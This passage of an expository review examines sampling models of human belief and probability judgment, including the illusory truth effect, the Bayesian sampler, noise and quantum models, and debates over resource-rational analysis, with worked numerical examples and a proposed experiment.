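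In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel found a similar curve in daily life. They sent people five text messages a day for 15 days, each containing a trivia statement to rate for interest. In a final survey, 435 people rated the truth of ten statements they were seeing for the first, second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth time. The regression treated each doubling of exposures as one step, and ratings rose by about 0.25 points per step on a six-point scale. The rise was equal for true and false statements. Ratings did not differ reliably between statements repeated on consecutive days and those repeated at longer intervals, but the consecutive messages were also more recent, which could have hidden a benefit of spacing.

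The repaired sampling model's curve has the same general shape, but only because Madhyastha put a logarithm into the salience formula. It also levels off too slowly. Without weights, nine repetitions produce 79 per cent of the rise that 27 produce, compared with 93 per cent in Hassan and Barber's data.

Several other theories predict a curve that flattens. The trust account predicts this once belief has passed one half. Hassan and Barber derive the curve from fluency, because the brain's response to a repeated stimulus declines by less each time. Links between remembered concepts might also strengthen less with each repetition. A six-point scale also leaves little room for increases once ratings are high.

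Some simple models cannot reproduce the curve. Fazio and colleagues simulated one in which every showing leaves an equally faithful copy in memory, and belief depends on how strongly the statement matches everything stored. The model fitted much better when they assumed that people store later repetitions less faithfully, perhaps because they attend to them less.

A person who counted every copy as a separate supporting memory would not match the data either. If they start with M relevant memories, the rise in belief after r showings is proportional to r/(M + r). In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, the first showing produced half the rise that 27 showings did, which would require M to be about 1. After 27 showings, nearly all the person's relevant memories would then be copies of the claim and they would be almost certain of it, but the actual average rating was 4.87 out of 6.

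### What people do when they first meet a claim

In the meta-analysis, the strongest influences on the repetition effect came from the exposure phase. The effect was 0.47 when participants just read or heard the statements, 0.42 when they did a task unrelated to truth, such as rating interest, and only 0.10 when they judged whether the statements were true. If the experimenters indicated during exposure that a statement was false, people later rated it as less true than new statements, with an average effect of −0.18.

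Salience alone can't explain this reversal, because a cue that a statement is false doesn't obviously make it harder to recall. People may store a truth label with the statement. In the sampling model, a memory labelled false would then count against the claim. If people just ignored such memories, the effect would fall to zero but not become negative.

The average of −0.18 is only indirect evidence about labels, because it combines several kinds of cue and Ye and colleagues did not adjust it for other differences between the studies. Unreliable sources, expressions of doubt and feedback that a statement was false all reduced the repetition effect, but simple "false" labels did not reliably change it. Some of these comparisons rest on only a few results. A person who remembers that a statement is false can give the correct answer without drawing a sample of memories.

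Labels could also explain the weak effect after an initial truth judgment. Suppose people call half of the statements true and half false, then treat the memory of each verdict as evidence. Their ratings would rise for the statements they called true and fall for those they called false, leaving the average almost unchanged. An average effect of 0.10 could therefore be the average of two large effects in opposite directions. To check this, researchers would need to analyse the statements each person first called true separately from those the person called false.

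This would fit a finding in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. In an experiment that varied only the exposure task, the size of the effect differed widely among people who had sorted statements into categories, with a standard deviation of 0.29 on a rating scale from −1 to 1. Among people who had judged whether the statements were true, the standard deviation was only 0.02. But this difference could also arise if judging truth made everyone consult their knowledge and stop relying on ease of processing.

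The protection seems to wear off. In *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014) had people judge truth in both phases and found no repetition effect after ten minutes, but found one after a week. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the protection lasts about two days. People may forget their judgment of a statement before they forget the statement itself, and then treat the unlabelled memory as support. To explain these results, the sampling model needs truth labels and a rule that unlabelled memories count in a claim's favour, neither of which is part of the salience formula.

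### Delay and warnings

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured how the effect changes over time. Participants sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated a different quarter of them immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, each time mixed with new statements. Among the 567 people analysed, repetition raised ratings on a seven-point scale by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month.

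Fading salience could produce this decline, but not with Madhyastha's formula as it stands. The formula adds at most 1 for recency, so a single repetition gives a salience of 2.69 when fresh and 1.69 when old. For a claim with evenly balanced evidence and no weights, the effect would fall by less than half, from 23 percentage points to 13. Henderson and colleagues found a fall of almost four fifths, so the boost from the repetition itself must also fade.

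The timing of the effect is some evidence against the idea that people use correct weights. To correct for a repetition, they have to know that a statement comes to mind easily because they have just read it. They should know this best immediately after the exposure phase, but the effect was largest then. Henderson and colleagues also point out that the result contradicts the theory that repetition becomes more persuasive as people forget where they read a statement. People could still be using weights, though, because salience is also highest at first and its effect may be larger than any correction.

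Warnings about the illusory truth effect should help only people who don't already correct fully for repetition. Nadarevic and Aßfalg found that such warnings reduced the effect, though *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* notes that they don't eliminate it. This fits the idea that people normally correct too little or not at all, but warnings might also reduce the effect by making people suspicious of any statement they recognise.

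The meta-analysis found no reliable benefit from warnings, but researchers had mostly warned people that some statements were false, without explaining how repetition affects memory. Ye and colleagues also excluded studies of interventions designed to reduce the effect.

### Plausible claims and reliable surroundings

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook's data on plausibility don't distinguish unweighted sampling from fluency or trust as explanations. A better test of the sampling models would use claims that people have encountered many times. After 27 repetitions, unweighted sampling predicts that belief rises by 32 percentage points for a claim with 20 per cent support but only 15 for one with 80 per cent support. With correct weights and five draws, the predicted increases are 5 and 7 points, slightly larger for the more plausible claim. After a single repetition, the two predicted patterns differ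 much less.

The evidence on whether people adjust to settings where many statements are false is mixed. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, the share of statements that were true had no reliable influence on the repetition effect, but the estimate is imprecise. Moving from all false to all true statements changed the effect by −0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.35. The interval extends about as far in each direction as the size of the whole illusory truth effect. Participants who know little about the statements may also have no idea how many are true.

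Schmidt and Heck directly varied the share of true statements in the test phase, setting it at either 30 or 70 per cent. Participants who were rewarded relied less on repetition when they expected mostly false statements. Orchinik and colleagues found results in the same direction in their source-quality experiment.

Bell et al. (2025) found no such adjustment in their advertising study, although advertising made up 60 per cent of the material in one condition and 20 per cent in the other. People may not have treated advertising as a sign that the other statements were false, so this result need not conflict with Schmidt and Heck's.

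### Which sampling models remain plausible

A model in which people draw five or more memories and weight them correctly fits worst. It matches the effect of a single short exposure only if salience rises by an implausibly large amount. Under this model, the effect should also be weakest when people best know why a statement comes to mind.

People who draw only one or two memories could still be using correct weights. With only one memory (N = 1), the weights make no difference, so this model produces a large effect. It also explains why time limits and money had so little influence, if people almost never draw another memory. The smaller effect among careful, undistracted students might come from those who drew more memories.

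Unweighted sampling explains the size of the effect, why extra time changes little whatever the number of draws, and why a warning could help. Sampling with weights that correct too little explains the same things if the correction is weak, and would also allow careful thought to reduce the effect without removing it. The existing data can't distinguish these models from each other, or from the simpler idea that people judge a statement by how easy it feels and don't sample memories at all.

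### An experiment to separate them

To distinguish the remaining explanations, researchers would need to know what people have in memory and control how many memories they consult. They could have participants read 40 short reports about an invented factory, each from a different and equally reliable informant. Eight informants would expect the factory to close and 32 would not. A computer would tell participants that a replay is not new evidence, then replay some of the eight reports predicting closure. Pilot studies would find how many replays make a report predicting closure four times as likely to come to mind as an opposing one.

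Participants would recall one, two or five reports, wait until a fixed time had passed, and then estimate what percentage of the informants expected the factory to close. The fixed time would keep the number of memories separate from the time available for thought, and a percentage would avoid the problem with true-or-false answers. With 40 reports in memory, recalling five would not use up too many of them, so the models that assume independent draws should be approximately right. They predict these average answers:

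| How people use their memories | One report | Two reports | Five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| Weights that assume supporting reports are twice as salient | 50% | 42% | 36% |
| No weights | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ease alone, without sampling | Above 20% | About the same | About the same |

The correct answer is 20 per cent. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 200 people in each condition would give a margin of error of about 4 points, enough to distinguish the three sampling models when people recall five reports.

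To separate unweighted sampling from a feeling of ease, the researchers would compare people who recalled the same mixture of reports but had seen different numbers of replays. If people don't weight the reports they recall, they should all give the same answer. If they weight them correctly, more replays should lower the answer, because each supporting report then counts for less. If they rely on the feeling of ease, more replays should raise it.

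What people recall may depend on what they already believe, so the computer would choose the reports for a second set of participants. It would select one, two or five at random, again giving supporting reports four times the weight, and show them just before the judgment. Differences in these participants' answers would show how the sample itself affects belief. Half of them would also see how often the computer had replayed each report. If this brought their answers closer to 20 per cent, it would suggest that people can correct for salience when they have the information they need.

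Asking for several memories might make people sample when they normally wouldn't. A final group would therefore give an estimate without first recalling any reports. If the other groups had shown that people use correct weights, this group's average estimate would indicate how many memories people ordinarily consult. An average of 35 per cent would suggest two memories, and 25 per cent about five.

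## Whether sampling explains incoherent probability judgments

People also misjudge probabilities when nothing has made some memories more vivid or familiar than others. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who fitted the stereotype of a feminist. People rated her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, and they describe judgments that break the rules of probability as incoherent.

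Sampling alone doesn't fully explain why people's probability judgments are incoherent. If people drew a few fair samples for each question and counted how often the event occurred, their answers would often contradict each other, but the contradictions would cancel out over many people. Many of the errors people make don't cancel out, so a sampling theory needs a further assumption.

### Adding imaginary cases to the count

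In *The Bayesian Sampler*, the further assumption is that people don't trust a small sample completely. Someone who recalls a single factory rumour, which came true, would conclude from counting that all such rumours come true. A more sensible person would remember that few things are certain. The model represents this general knowledge as a prior distribution over proportions, with one parameter, b, and no preference for high values over low ones. Using it has the same effect as adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the sample. After S successes in N fair draws, the person reports

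(S + b) / (N + 2b).

With b = 1, one rumour that came true gives an answer of 2/3. If the true probability is p, then S averages N · p, and the average answer is

N/(N + 2b) · p + b/(N + 2b).

With five draws and b = 1, people would report a true probability of 0.9 as 0.79 on average and a true probability of 0.1 as 0.21. This matches the common finding that people avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. Psychologists call this avoidance conservatism, a term they also use for revising beliefs too slowly.

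The adjustment introduces bias but reduces variance. With five draws, it lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.026 when the true probability is 0.5, but raises it from 0.018 to 0.022 when the true probability is 0.9. If all probabilities were equally common, the error would fall by 29 per cent. The best amount of adjustment depends on how often extreme probabilities occur. To estimate this roughly, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater looked at how often British English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance", and what probabilities people attach to them. The best-fitting b was 0.27, which would turn 0.9 into 0.86 with five draws.

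This bias always pulls estimates towards one half, whichever side is more salient. With five draws and b = 1, a claim with 20 per cent support gets an average estimate of 29 per cent, and one with 80 per cent support gets 71 per cent. Repetition makes people believe both kinds of claim more, so the Bayesian sampler can't explain the illusory truth effect. Its adjustment doesn't correct for salience either. If the memories supporting a false claim come to mind so easily that they make up half of all draws, the average estimate is still 50 per cent.

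### Why combinations seem too likely

Suppose Linda has a 10 per cent chance of being a bank teller and an 8 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller. With five draws for each question and b = 1, the average answers are 21 and 20 per cent, which are in the right order. To produce the fallacy in the average answers, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater allow people to draw fewer samples for a combination, because they have to check each sample for two things. With only two draws for the feminist bank teller, the average answer to that question rises to 29 per cent, and the person commits the fallacy about 65 per cent of the time.

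The smaller sample would also explain why people's answers vary more for combinations. But the explanation of the fallacy depends on assuming this smaller sample, which researchers infer from the judgments and have not observed. More impressively, the model predicts when the fallacy should be rare. If Linda had a 50 per cent chance of being a bank teller, the average answers would be 50 per cent for bank teller and 29 per cent for the combination. Experiments have found that people commit the fallacy less often than chance would produce for some combinations. Some rival theories, in which people average the probabilities of the two parts, don't allow for this.

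The same pull explains why the parts of an event can together seem more likely than the whole. Suppose that 90 per cent of deaths have natural causes, split equally between heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. With five draws and b = 1, people would on average estimate each part at 36 per cent, for a total of 107 per cent, but natural causes as a whole at 79 per cent. The total is too high because the pull raises each of the three estimates.

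If people's probability judgments are pulled towards one half, the pulls cancel when both sides of an equation have the same number of terms. For example, the probabilities of rain and of cold should add up to the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. In earlier experiments, people's answers satisfied this rule on average, though not for every pair of events. They broke rules with more terms on one side, in the direction that the pull predicts. This pattern is hard to explain if people are simply bad at probability.

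A different prior would remove the incoherence. Someone judging rain and cold could add one imaginary day for each of the four combinations of wet or dry with cold or warm. "Rain and cold" would then get one of the four days and "rain" would get two, so the average answers would add up correctly if every question got the same number of draws. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater acknowledge this, but suggest that people use one all-purpose prior because it is often unclear whether a question is about a single event or a combination.

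People could also avoid the conjunction fallacy by judging both statements from the same remembered cases, since no sample can contain more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Yet the fallacy is more common when people compare the two statements directly, which is when reusing a sample should be easiest. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater tentatively suggest that people keep only a tally of their samples, so they have to draw a new sample for each new question.

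### Misreading memories instead of adjusting them

Costello and Watts, in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, set out a rival model in which people do take the sample proportion as their answer, but sometimes misread a sample. A person trying to recall whether past rumours came true might remember a false one as true, or the reverse. If the person misreads each sample with probability d, the average answer is

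(1 − d) · p + d · (1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

The first term on the left covers events that happened and were read correctly, and the second covers events that didn't happen but were misread as having happened. Errors raise the estimated probability of a rare event, because there are more non-events to misread, and lower that of a common one.

This is the same average as the Bayesian sampler's if

d = b / (N + 2b).

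With five draws and b = 1, d is 1/7, so a person who misread one sample in seven would also turn 0.9 into 0.79 and 0.1 into 0.21. The noise model explains the conjunction fallacy by assuming that people misread combinations more often, while the Bayesian sampler assumes that they draw fewer samples for them. The average results described so far therefore cannot distinguish between the two models.

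The models differ in what should happen when people think for longer. Drawing more samples would reduce the Bayesian sampler's bias, because real cases would outnumber the imaginary ones. It would not reduce the bias from misreading samples or from counting salient memories without weighting them.

### The test with conditional probabilities

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given another, such as the probability that a frosty day is also icy. In the Bayesian sampler, people imagine frosty days and judge how many are icy, so the average answer follows the usual formula, with P(A | B) in place of p. In the original noise model, they draw days of all kinds, pick out those they read as frosty, and calculate what proportion of these they also read as icy. The average is then

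[(1 − 2d)² · P(A and B) + d(1 − 2d) · (P(A) + P(B)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d) · P(B) + d].

Suppose that 10 per cent of days are frosty, 10 per cent are icy and 9 per cent are both, so 90 per cent of frosty days are icy. With d = 1/7, the Bayesian sampler gives an average answer of 79 per cent, but the noise model gives only 40 per cent. The noise model's answer is lower because 60 per cent of the days that the person reads as frosty were not frosty, and few of those were icy.

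Zhu, Sanborn and Chater tested this with 59 students, who estimated the chances of different kinds of weather in England. One pair of events was icy and frosty, both uncommon, and the other was normal and typical, both common. Students answered 20 questions about each pair, three times. The researchers combined the answers in four ways that should each give zero under the noise model. For example, the probability of ice on frosty days and on other days, each weighted by how common such days are, should add up to the overall probability of ice. The Bayesian sampler predicted results above zero for icy and frosty, and below zero for normal and typical. Seven of the eight results differed reliably from zero, all in the predicted direction.

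The Bayesian sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, compared with 18 for the noise model and one for simple counting. In another experiment, 84 students judged the pairs cold and rainy, and windy and cloudy. The events in each of these pairs are less closely related, so the Bayesian sampler and the noise model make similar predictions, and the four combinations were mostly close to zero. The Bayesian sampler best fit 52 students and the noise model 32.

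"Icy" and "frosty" are almost synonyms, so students might have read "icy or frosty" as two names for one thing, but leaving out all the "or" questions hardly changed the results. A more serious limitation is that the noise model could be modified to treat conditional probabilities as the Bayesian sampler does. In that version, people would imagine only frosty days but sometimes misread whether they were icy, and the two models' averages would again be the same. The experiments are therefore evidence about how people handle conditions, but provide little evidence about whether people adjust their samples or misread them.

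One finding about conditional probabilities favours the original noise model. People sometimes judge C more likely than B once they know A is true, yet judge "A and B" more likely than "A and C". The noise model can produce this pattern with suitable settings, but the Bayesian sampler can't, because it pulls the estimates equally towards one half, which can't reverse their order.

### How much repeated answers vary

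*A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, by Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, shows how to distinguish adjustment from misreading by how much a person's answers vary when a question is repeated. Answers vary because each is based on new draws. Suppose the event never happens. A person who draws fairly and then adjusts always counts zero successes, and with five draws and b = 1 always answers 1/7, or 14 per cent. A person who has a 1/7 chance of misreading each sample also averages 14 per cent, but the answers have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points because the number of misread samples changes each time.

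If m is the average answer to a question, the variance of the answers is

m(1 − m)/N with misreading, and

m(1 − m)/N − d(1 − d)/N with adjustment.

Both formulas give a variance that is highest when m is one half. It falls to zero at 0 and 1 with misreading, and at d and 1 − d with adjustment. Sundh and colleagues plotted variance against m(1 − m) and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives 1/N. A negative intercept is a sign of adjustment.

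They applied this method to the two weather experiments and two new ones, the second of which asked about future events such as an early British election. The line crossed below zero in all four. They then estimated the model's parameters:

| Experiment | Participants | Sample size (N) | Prior (b) | Pull towards one half (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, first 2020 experiment | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
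| Weather, second 2020 experiment | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Weather, new | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The estimates of b are close to the 0.27 from British English texts, a different kind of data. The estimated sample sizes are small, but they depend on the method. An earlier method had put the median at 10 draws in the first experiment and 48 in the second. In simulations where Sundh and colleagues knew the true sample size, that method overestimated it by 20 draws on average. The new method overestimated it by less than one draw on average, although individual estimates were still off by about seven.

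The evidence for adjustment is clear only at the group level. Each variance came from three answers, and only 76 of the 323 individual participants had a reliably negative crossing point. Participants with larger estimated samples also showed less pull towards one half, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. But both estimates came from the same fitted line, so errors in that line could have contributed to the relationship.

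Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, reached a different conclusion from the 2020 data. Powell points out that the straight-line method doesn't require a person's underlying probabilities to be coherent, and doesn't check how often people give answers that the Bayesian sampler rules out. For instance, the estimates for the first experiment imply that nobody should answer below 8 per cent. Powell instead modelled each answer, allowing for people rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 per cent and for occasional answers that fit neither model. The analysis also pooled information across participants, which makes the estimates for each person more stable.

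The average answers favoured the Bayesian sampler's account of conditional probabilities, as they had in 2020, but the individual answers favoured misreading over adjustment. In Powell's best model, people asked about frosty days imagine only frosty days but misread some of them.

Answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent are especially useful for distinguishing adjustment from misreading. If an event never happens and a person draws three samples, misreading each with probability 0.08, they will answer zero 78 per cent of the time, whereas with adjustment they will never answer zero. However, some people may answer zero without sampling, because they have worked out that something is impossible, and rounding can turn 2 per cent into zero. How a researcher treats these answers can affect which model is favoured, so the choice between adjustment and misreading remains open.

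### When each draw resembles the last

Both models assume that each draw is independent of the one before. But when people list animals, consecutive answers tend to be related. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) proposes that people search for possibilities in a similar way, by making small changes to the one they have in mind. Psychologists call this local sampling. It also lets people consider possibilities they have never encountered and so could not recall.

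The model uses a standard statistical method, Markov chain Monte Carlo. The person starts with some hypothesis h and thinks of a similar one, h′. They move to h′ with probability

min[1, P(data | h′) · P(h′) / (P(data | h) · P(h))].

A person who holds hypothesis h considers another hypothesis and either moves to it or stays with h and counts h again. They always accept a more probable hypothesis and sometimes accept a less probable one. They only have to judge which hypothesis is more probable and by how much, because the denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for both and cancels. In the long run, they spend time on each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability, but in a short run their answer depends on where they started.

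Sampling in which each draw depends on the last gives a simple explanation of anchoring. Suppose a factory has 200 workers, and a person is asked whether it has more or fewer than 600 before estimating the number. The person starts at 600, and each new draw is on average 80 per cent as far from 200 as the last. The average is about 331 after five draws and about 205 after twenty, so people who stop early end up too close to the starting number. This fits the earlier finding that people adjust further from an anchor when the penalty for errors is higher.

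Local sampling also explains why the wording of a question can raise or lower the probability people give. "Death from natural causes" and "death from heart disease, cancer or any other natural cause" describe the same event. Psychologists call listing examples in this way unpacking. People tend to give a higher probability when the examples are typical and a lower one when they are unusual. The pull towards one half can explain why separate judgments of the parts add up to more than the judgment of the whole, but not why a single judgment changes with the wording.

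The object mentioned in a question could affect the answer by setting where sampling starts. Suppose someone knows a room contains a table and wonders whether the next object they find will begin with C. The only possibilities are a chair (40 per cent), a cannon (5 per cent), a lamp (50 per cent) and a tractor (5 per cent), so the right answer is 45 per cent. For simplicity, suppose also that the person is equally likely to think of any of the other three objects next. If the question mentions a chair, they start there. They always accept the lamp but accept the cannon or the tractor only one time in eight, and otherwise stay with the chair, so the next draw begins with C 62.5 per cent of the time. If the question mentions a cannon, they accept whatever comes to mind next, and only the chair begins with C, so the probability is 33 per cent. With enough draws, both versions of the question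 would lead to 45 per cent.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran experiments on scenes of this kind, in which people knew of one object and judged how likely others were. As their model predicted, typical examples raised the judged probability and unusual examples lowered it within the same task. The model also predicts that time pressure and distraction change the size of these effects, because they give people less chance to move away from the starting point. The experiments only partly confirmed this. The first result shows that examples influence what people consider, but memory models based on similarity might also predict it. The effect of time tests sampling more directly, but the evidence for it is weaker.

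Dasgupta and colleagues use the same model to explain why averaging several guesses by one person improves accuracy less than averaging guesses by different people. One person's guesses resemble each other, so they tend to share errors.

### From one chain of samples to many kinds of answer

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* combines local sampling with the adjustment for small samples. "Autocorrelated" means that later values depend on earlier ones. Suppose a person briefly sees 24 dots and has to say whether there were more than 25. In the model, the person samples possible numbers of dots until one answer leads the other by a fixed amount, then chooses the leading answer. The number of samples determines the response time. Their confidence is the share of samples that agree with the choice, adjusted towards one half.

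Suppose a person stops sampling when one answer leads by three, and b = 1. If the count is three to none, their confidence is 4/5, or 80 per cent. If it is six to three, their confidence is 7/11, or 64 per cent. The second decision takes more samples, so slower decisions should come with less confidence. The model can also produce errors that are slower than correct answers, as people's errors are under some conditions. A standard model of ideal decisions predicts equal times for both.

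The same rule can explain why estimates sometimes move away from a comparison value. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) describes experiments in which distant comparison values attracted people's estimates and nearby ones repelled them. If the comparison value is far from the truth, nearly every sample falls on the same side of it, so the person stops early, before moving far from it. If it is close, samples fall on both sides, and the person continues until one side has clearly more samples than the other. The last sample, which serves as the estimate, then tends to lie some distance from the comparison value.

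Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review further evidence from the random variation in people's answers. When people see the same pair of gambles twice and the average payoffs are similar, they reverse their choice about 25 per cent of the time. When one gamble is clearly better whatever payoff a person hopes for, two studies found inconsistency rates of only 2.4 and 5.5 per cent. Many theories treat this variation as a fixed amount of error in perception or response, but the rates should be similar if the errors came mainly from pressing the wrong key. In another experiment, which repeated identical trials, random variation in people's reasoning accounted for about two thirds of their departures from the ideal answer, after allowing for errors of perception and response.

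The variation also follows unusual patterns over time. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds, and one participant's record runs to 1,000 presses. Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but very large changes were more common than they would be under a bell curve. Errors were related to errors much earlier in the series, and large changes tended to follow large changes. Independent draws don't produce these patterns, but a version of local sampling that runs several searches at once and occasionally swaps between them does.

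However, tapping a key is very different from judging whether a rumour is true, and the best-fitting method differs between tasks. When people try to name heights at random, they hardly ever repeat themselves, whereas the basic local method repeats a value each time it rejects a new one. Castillo and colleagues report that these sequences are best matched by a method that runs several searches and tends to keep moving in the same direction. With so many methods to choose from, researchers can often find one that matches a pattern they already know about. A stronger test would fix the method using one task and then use it to predict the same person's answers in another.

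### Quantum models of judgment

Some psychologists think incoherent judgments call for different rules of probability. They model judgments with the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that the brain works like a quantum computer. In a simple version, an arrow represents the person's state of mind and each possible answer is a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction, so it is high when the arrow points nearly that way. Answering a question turns the arrow to the chosen direction, which affects the next answer.

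Suppose that after reading about Linda, a person's arrow is 20 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", and that those two directions are 60 degrees apart. The probability of "bank teller" on its own is cos² 80°, or 3 per cent. If the person first considers whether she is a feminist, the probability of both is cos² 20° × cos² 60°, or 22 per cent. The combination seems more likely than "bank teller" alone because thinking of Linda as a feminist turns the arrow part of the way towards "bank teller".

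Unlike the Bayesian sampler with independent draws, these models explain why the order of questions matters. An early version assumed that people consider the more likely event first. Because considering the second event can only lower the probability, the two events together can seem more likely than the less likely one, but never more likely than the more likely one.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) shows that people do make this double error. The paper reanalyses answers from 553 Americans who judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. In 58.5 per cent of judgments about two results together, people rated the combination as more likely than at least one of its parts. In about 22 per cent, they made the double error of rating it as more likely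 than both. If people had ranked the three probabilities at random, the figures would have been 67 and 33 per cent. The size of people's errors with "and" was almost uncorrelated with the size of their errors with "or" (0.03), although the early quantum model predicts that the two should go together.

Huang and colleagues, who collected these data from 1,451 people in all, developed a newer model, the quantum sequential sampler. It adds sampling and random error to the quantum account, so it allows double errors. They found that it predicted people's judgments better than the Bayesian sampler in several tests. Its extra flexibility probably helps, and Pothos worked on both papers, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in either model would be valuable. In an earlier comparison that tested rules such as the one about parts and wholes, Costello and Watts found that their noise model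 did better than a quantum model.

Imannezhad and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-5 the questions. It made conjunction errors in 18.8 per cent of judgments, and almost none of them were double errors. This pattern is closer to the early quantum model's than to people's, but with so few errors the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The Bayesian sampler can explain some of the human errors. The probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state should add up to 1, and people missed this total by 0.25 on average. Someone who drew three samples for each question, with b = 0.27 and an evenly balanced race, would miss it by 0.26 through chance alone. But the probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners in two states should also add up to 1, and people missed that total by 1.25. A pull towards one half can't explain a gap that large. Even if people tossed a coin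 to answer either 0 or 100 per cent each time, the average gap would be only 1.13.

Local sampling might help to explain why people's probability judgments are incoherent. A question about Biden winning Ohio and Trump winning Missouri gives people that combination as a starting point, and questions about the other three combinations of winners each do the same. If people stopped after a few draws, all four answers would be too high and would add up to more than 100%. Researchers could test this by comparing the quantum sequential sampler with a Bayesian sampler that starts from the combination named in the question.

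## Whether calling a bias resource-rational explains it

If people misjudge probabilities because they sample few memories, or sample them unevenly, we still need to explain why they sample that way. According to resource-rational analysis, nobody with the same limits could do better. This explains less if a researcher could have given the same answer for any other bias.

### From a limit to an explanation

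Here is how the five steps of Lieder and Griffiths apply to utility-weighted sampling.

| Step | In utility-weighted sampling |
|---|---|
| Describe the problem and its ideal solution | Choose the action with the highest expected utility |
| Posit the available operations and their costs | The person can recall and weight only N outcomes |
| Find the best procedure under those limits | Recall extreme outcomes more often than they occur |
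| Compare its predictions with data | Estimates of how common life events are; choices between doors |
| Refine the assumptions and repeat, or stop | Let expectations change as people learn the task |

Countless mental processes could produce the same answers in an experiment, and the third step narrows the search by looking for the best one. Lieder and Griffiths think this step also shows why a process exists, including the one that may lead people to overestimate extreme events. They would reserve the term "cognitive bias" for departures from the best use of limited resources, so this overestimation might not count as a bias, no matter how wrong the estimates were.

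Such an explanation requires that evolution or learning favoured the better process. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that this may not happen when many processes work about equally well. In the earlier example where the best sample size was ten, drawing seven or fourteen memories raises the total of error and penalty by only about 6 per cent, so evolution or learning would only weakly favour drawing ten.

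### How much the modeller chooses

In the same example, any number of draws is optimal for some penalty per draw. One draw is best if the penalty is 0.16, two if it is 0.04 and five if it is 0.0064. A researcher who is free to choose the penalty can therefore find that people are optimal however many draws they take. Calling the sample size optimal is informative only if the researcher measures the penalty separately or predicts how the sample size will change, such as doubling when the stakes quadruple.

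The researcher also decides which operations take effort. Suppose again that 20 per cent of the evidence supports a claim but half of the memories drawn do. With five draws, the average squared error is 0.14 for someone who simply counts and 0.04 for someone who weights each memory correctly. Weighting is the better method only if working out the weights adds a penalty of less than about 0.10. Either person can be resource-rational, depending on the penalty the researcher assumes, so the label doesn't help to decide which of them resembles real people.

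In a commentary published with the article, Sanborn and colleagues make this point in general terms. They argue that resource rationality can help researchers choose between models that share the same constraints, but can't settle what the constraints are. They defend sampling as an especially well-supported constraint. People draw samples one after another, so drawing more takes more time, and models in which people accumulate evidence over time have explained a great deal of behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths agree, and add that people could draw samples by recalling experiences, looking at parts of an object or imagining what might happen. Sanborn and his co-authors helped develop the Bayesian sampler, so they are not neutral judges. Their argument also doesn't show whether people weight the samples they draw.

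Other critics want stricter rules about what may count as a limit. Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that researchers appeal to limited time for decisions, limited storage for memory and limited effort for language, which encourages a new explanation for each finding. They would measure every limit by the amount of information that a mental system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory, and that researchers should test each limit independently. They concede that the independent measurements are often unavailable, and that revising the limits to fit the data can produce bad models of behaviour that is simply irrational.

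An exchange about a weight illusion shows how much freedom this leaves. Mandelbaum and colleagues report that when people lift a 250-gram box alone, then lift it together with two 30-gram boxes, the single box feels heavier than all three. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people might estimate volume and density separately, pull both estimates towards typical values, and multiply them. Suppose people move each estimate halfway to the typical value. If a typical object has the volume of 2.5 boxes and weighs 110 grams per box, the single box should feel like 315 grams and the three together like 293, which matches the illusion. If a typical object has the volume of two boxes and weighs 177 grams per box, the single box should feel like 320 grams and the three together like 350, so there should be no illusion. Both sets of values fit the reply's description of what people expect, so the model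 could have accommodated either result.

The best answer to this objection is a prediction made in advance. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer program that searched for the best strategy for choosing between bets whose payoffs people had to uncover one at a time. When stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, the program found a strategy that was new to researchers, which is to check what each bet pays in the likely case and take the first that pays enough. A later experiment found that people used it in those conditions. The method can also show where people fall short of the optimum. In simple perceptual decisions, people gather too much evidence to earn the most points per second. In planning tasks, they achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time.

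Evidence against resource rationality is harder to identify outside the laboratory. Davis and Marcus point to drunk drivers and to parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord. Lieder and Griffiths answer that a resource-rational mind does well on average across the situations it has adapted to, so individual disasters are not evidence against the theory. They add that human memory may suit ancestral conditions better than modern ones. But Rahnev observes that nobody can describe all the environments that shaped a person and their ancestors, so nobody can calculate that average.

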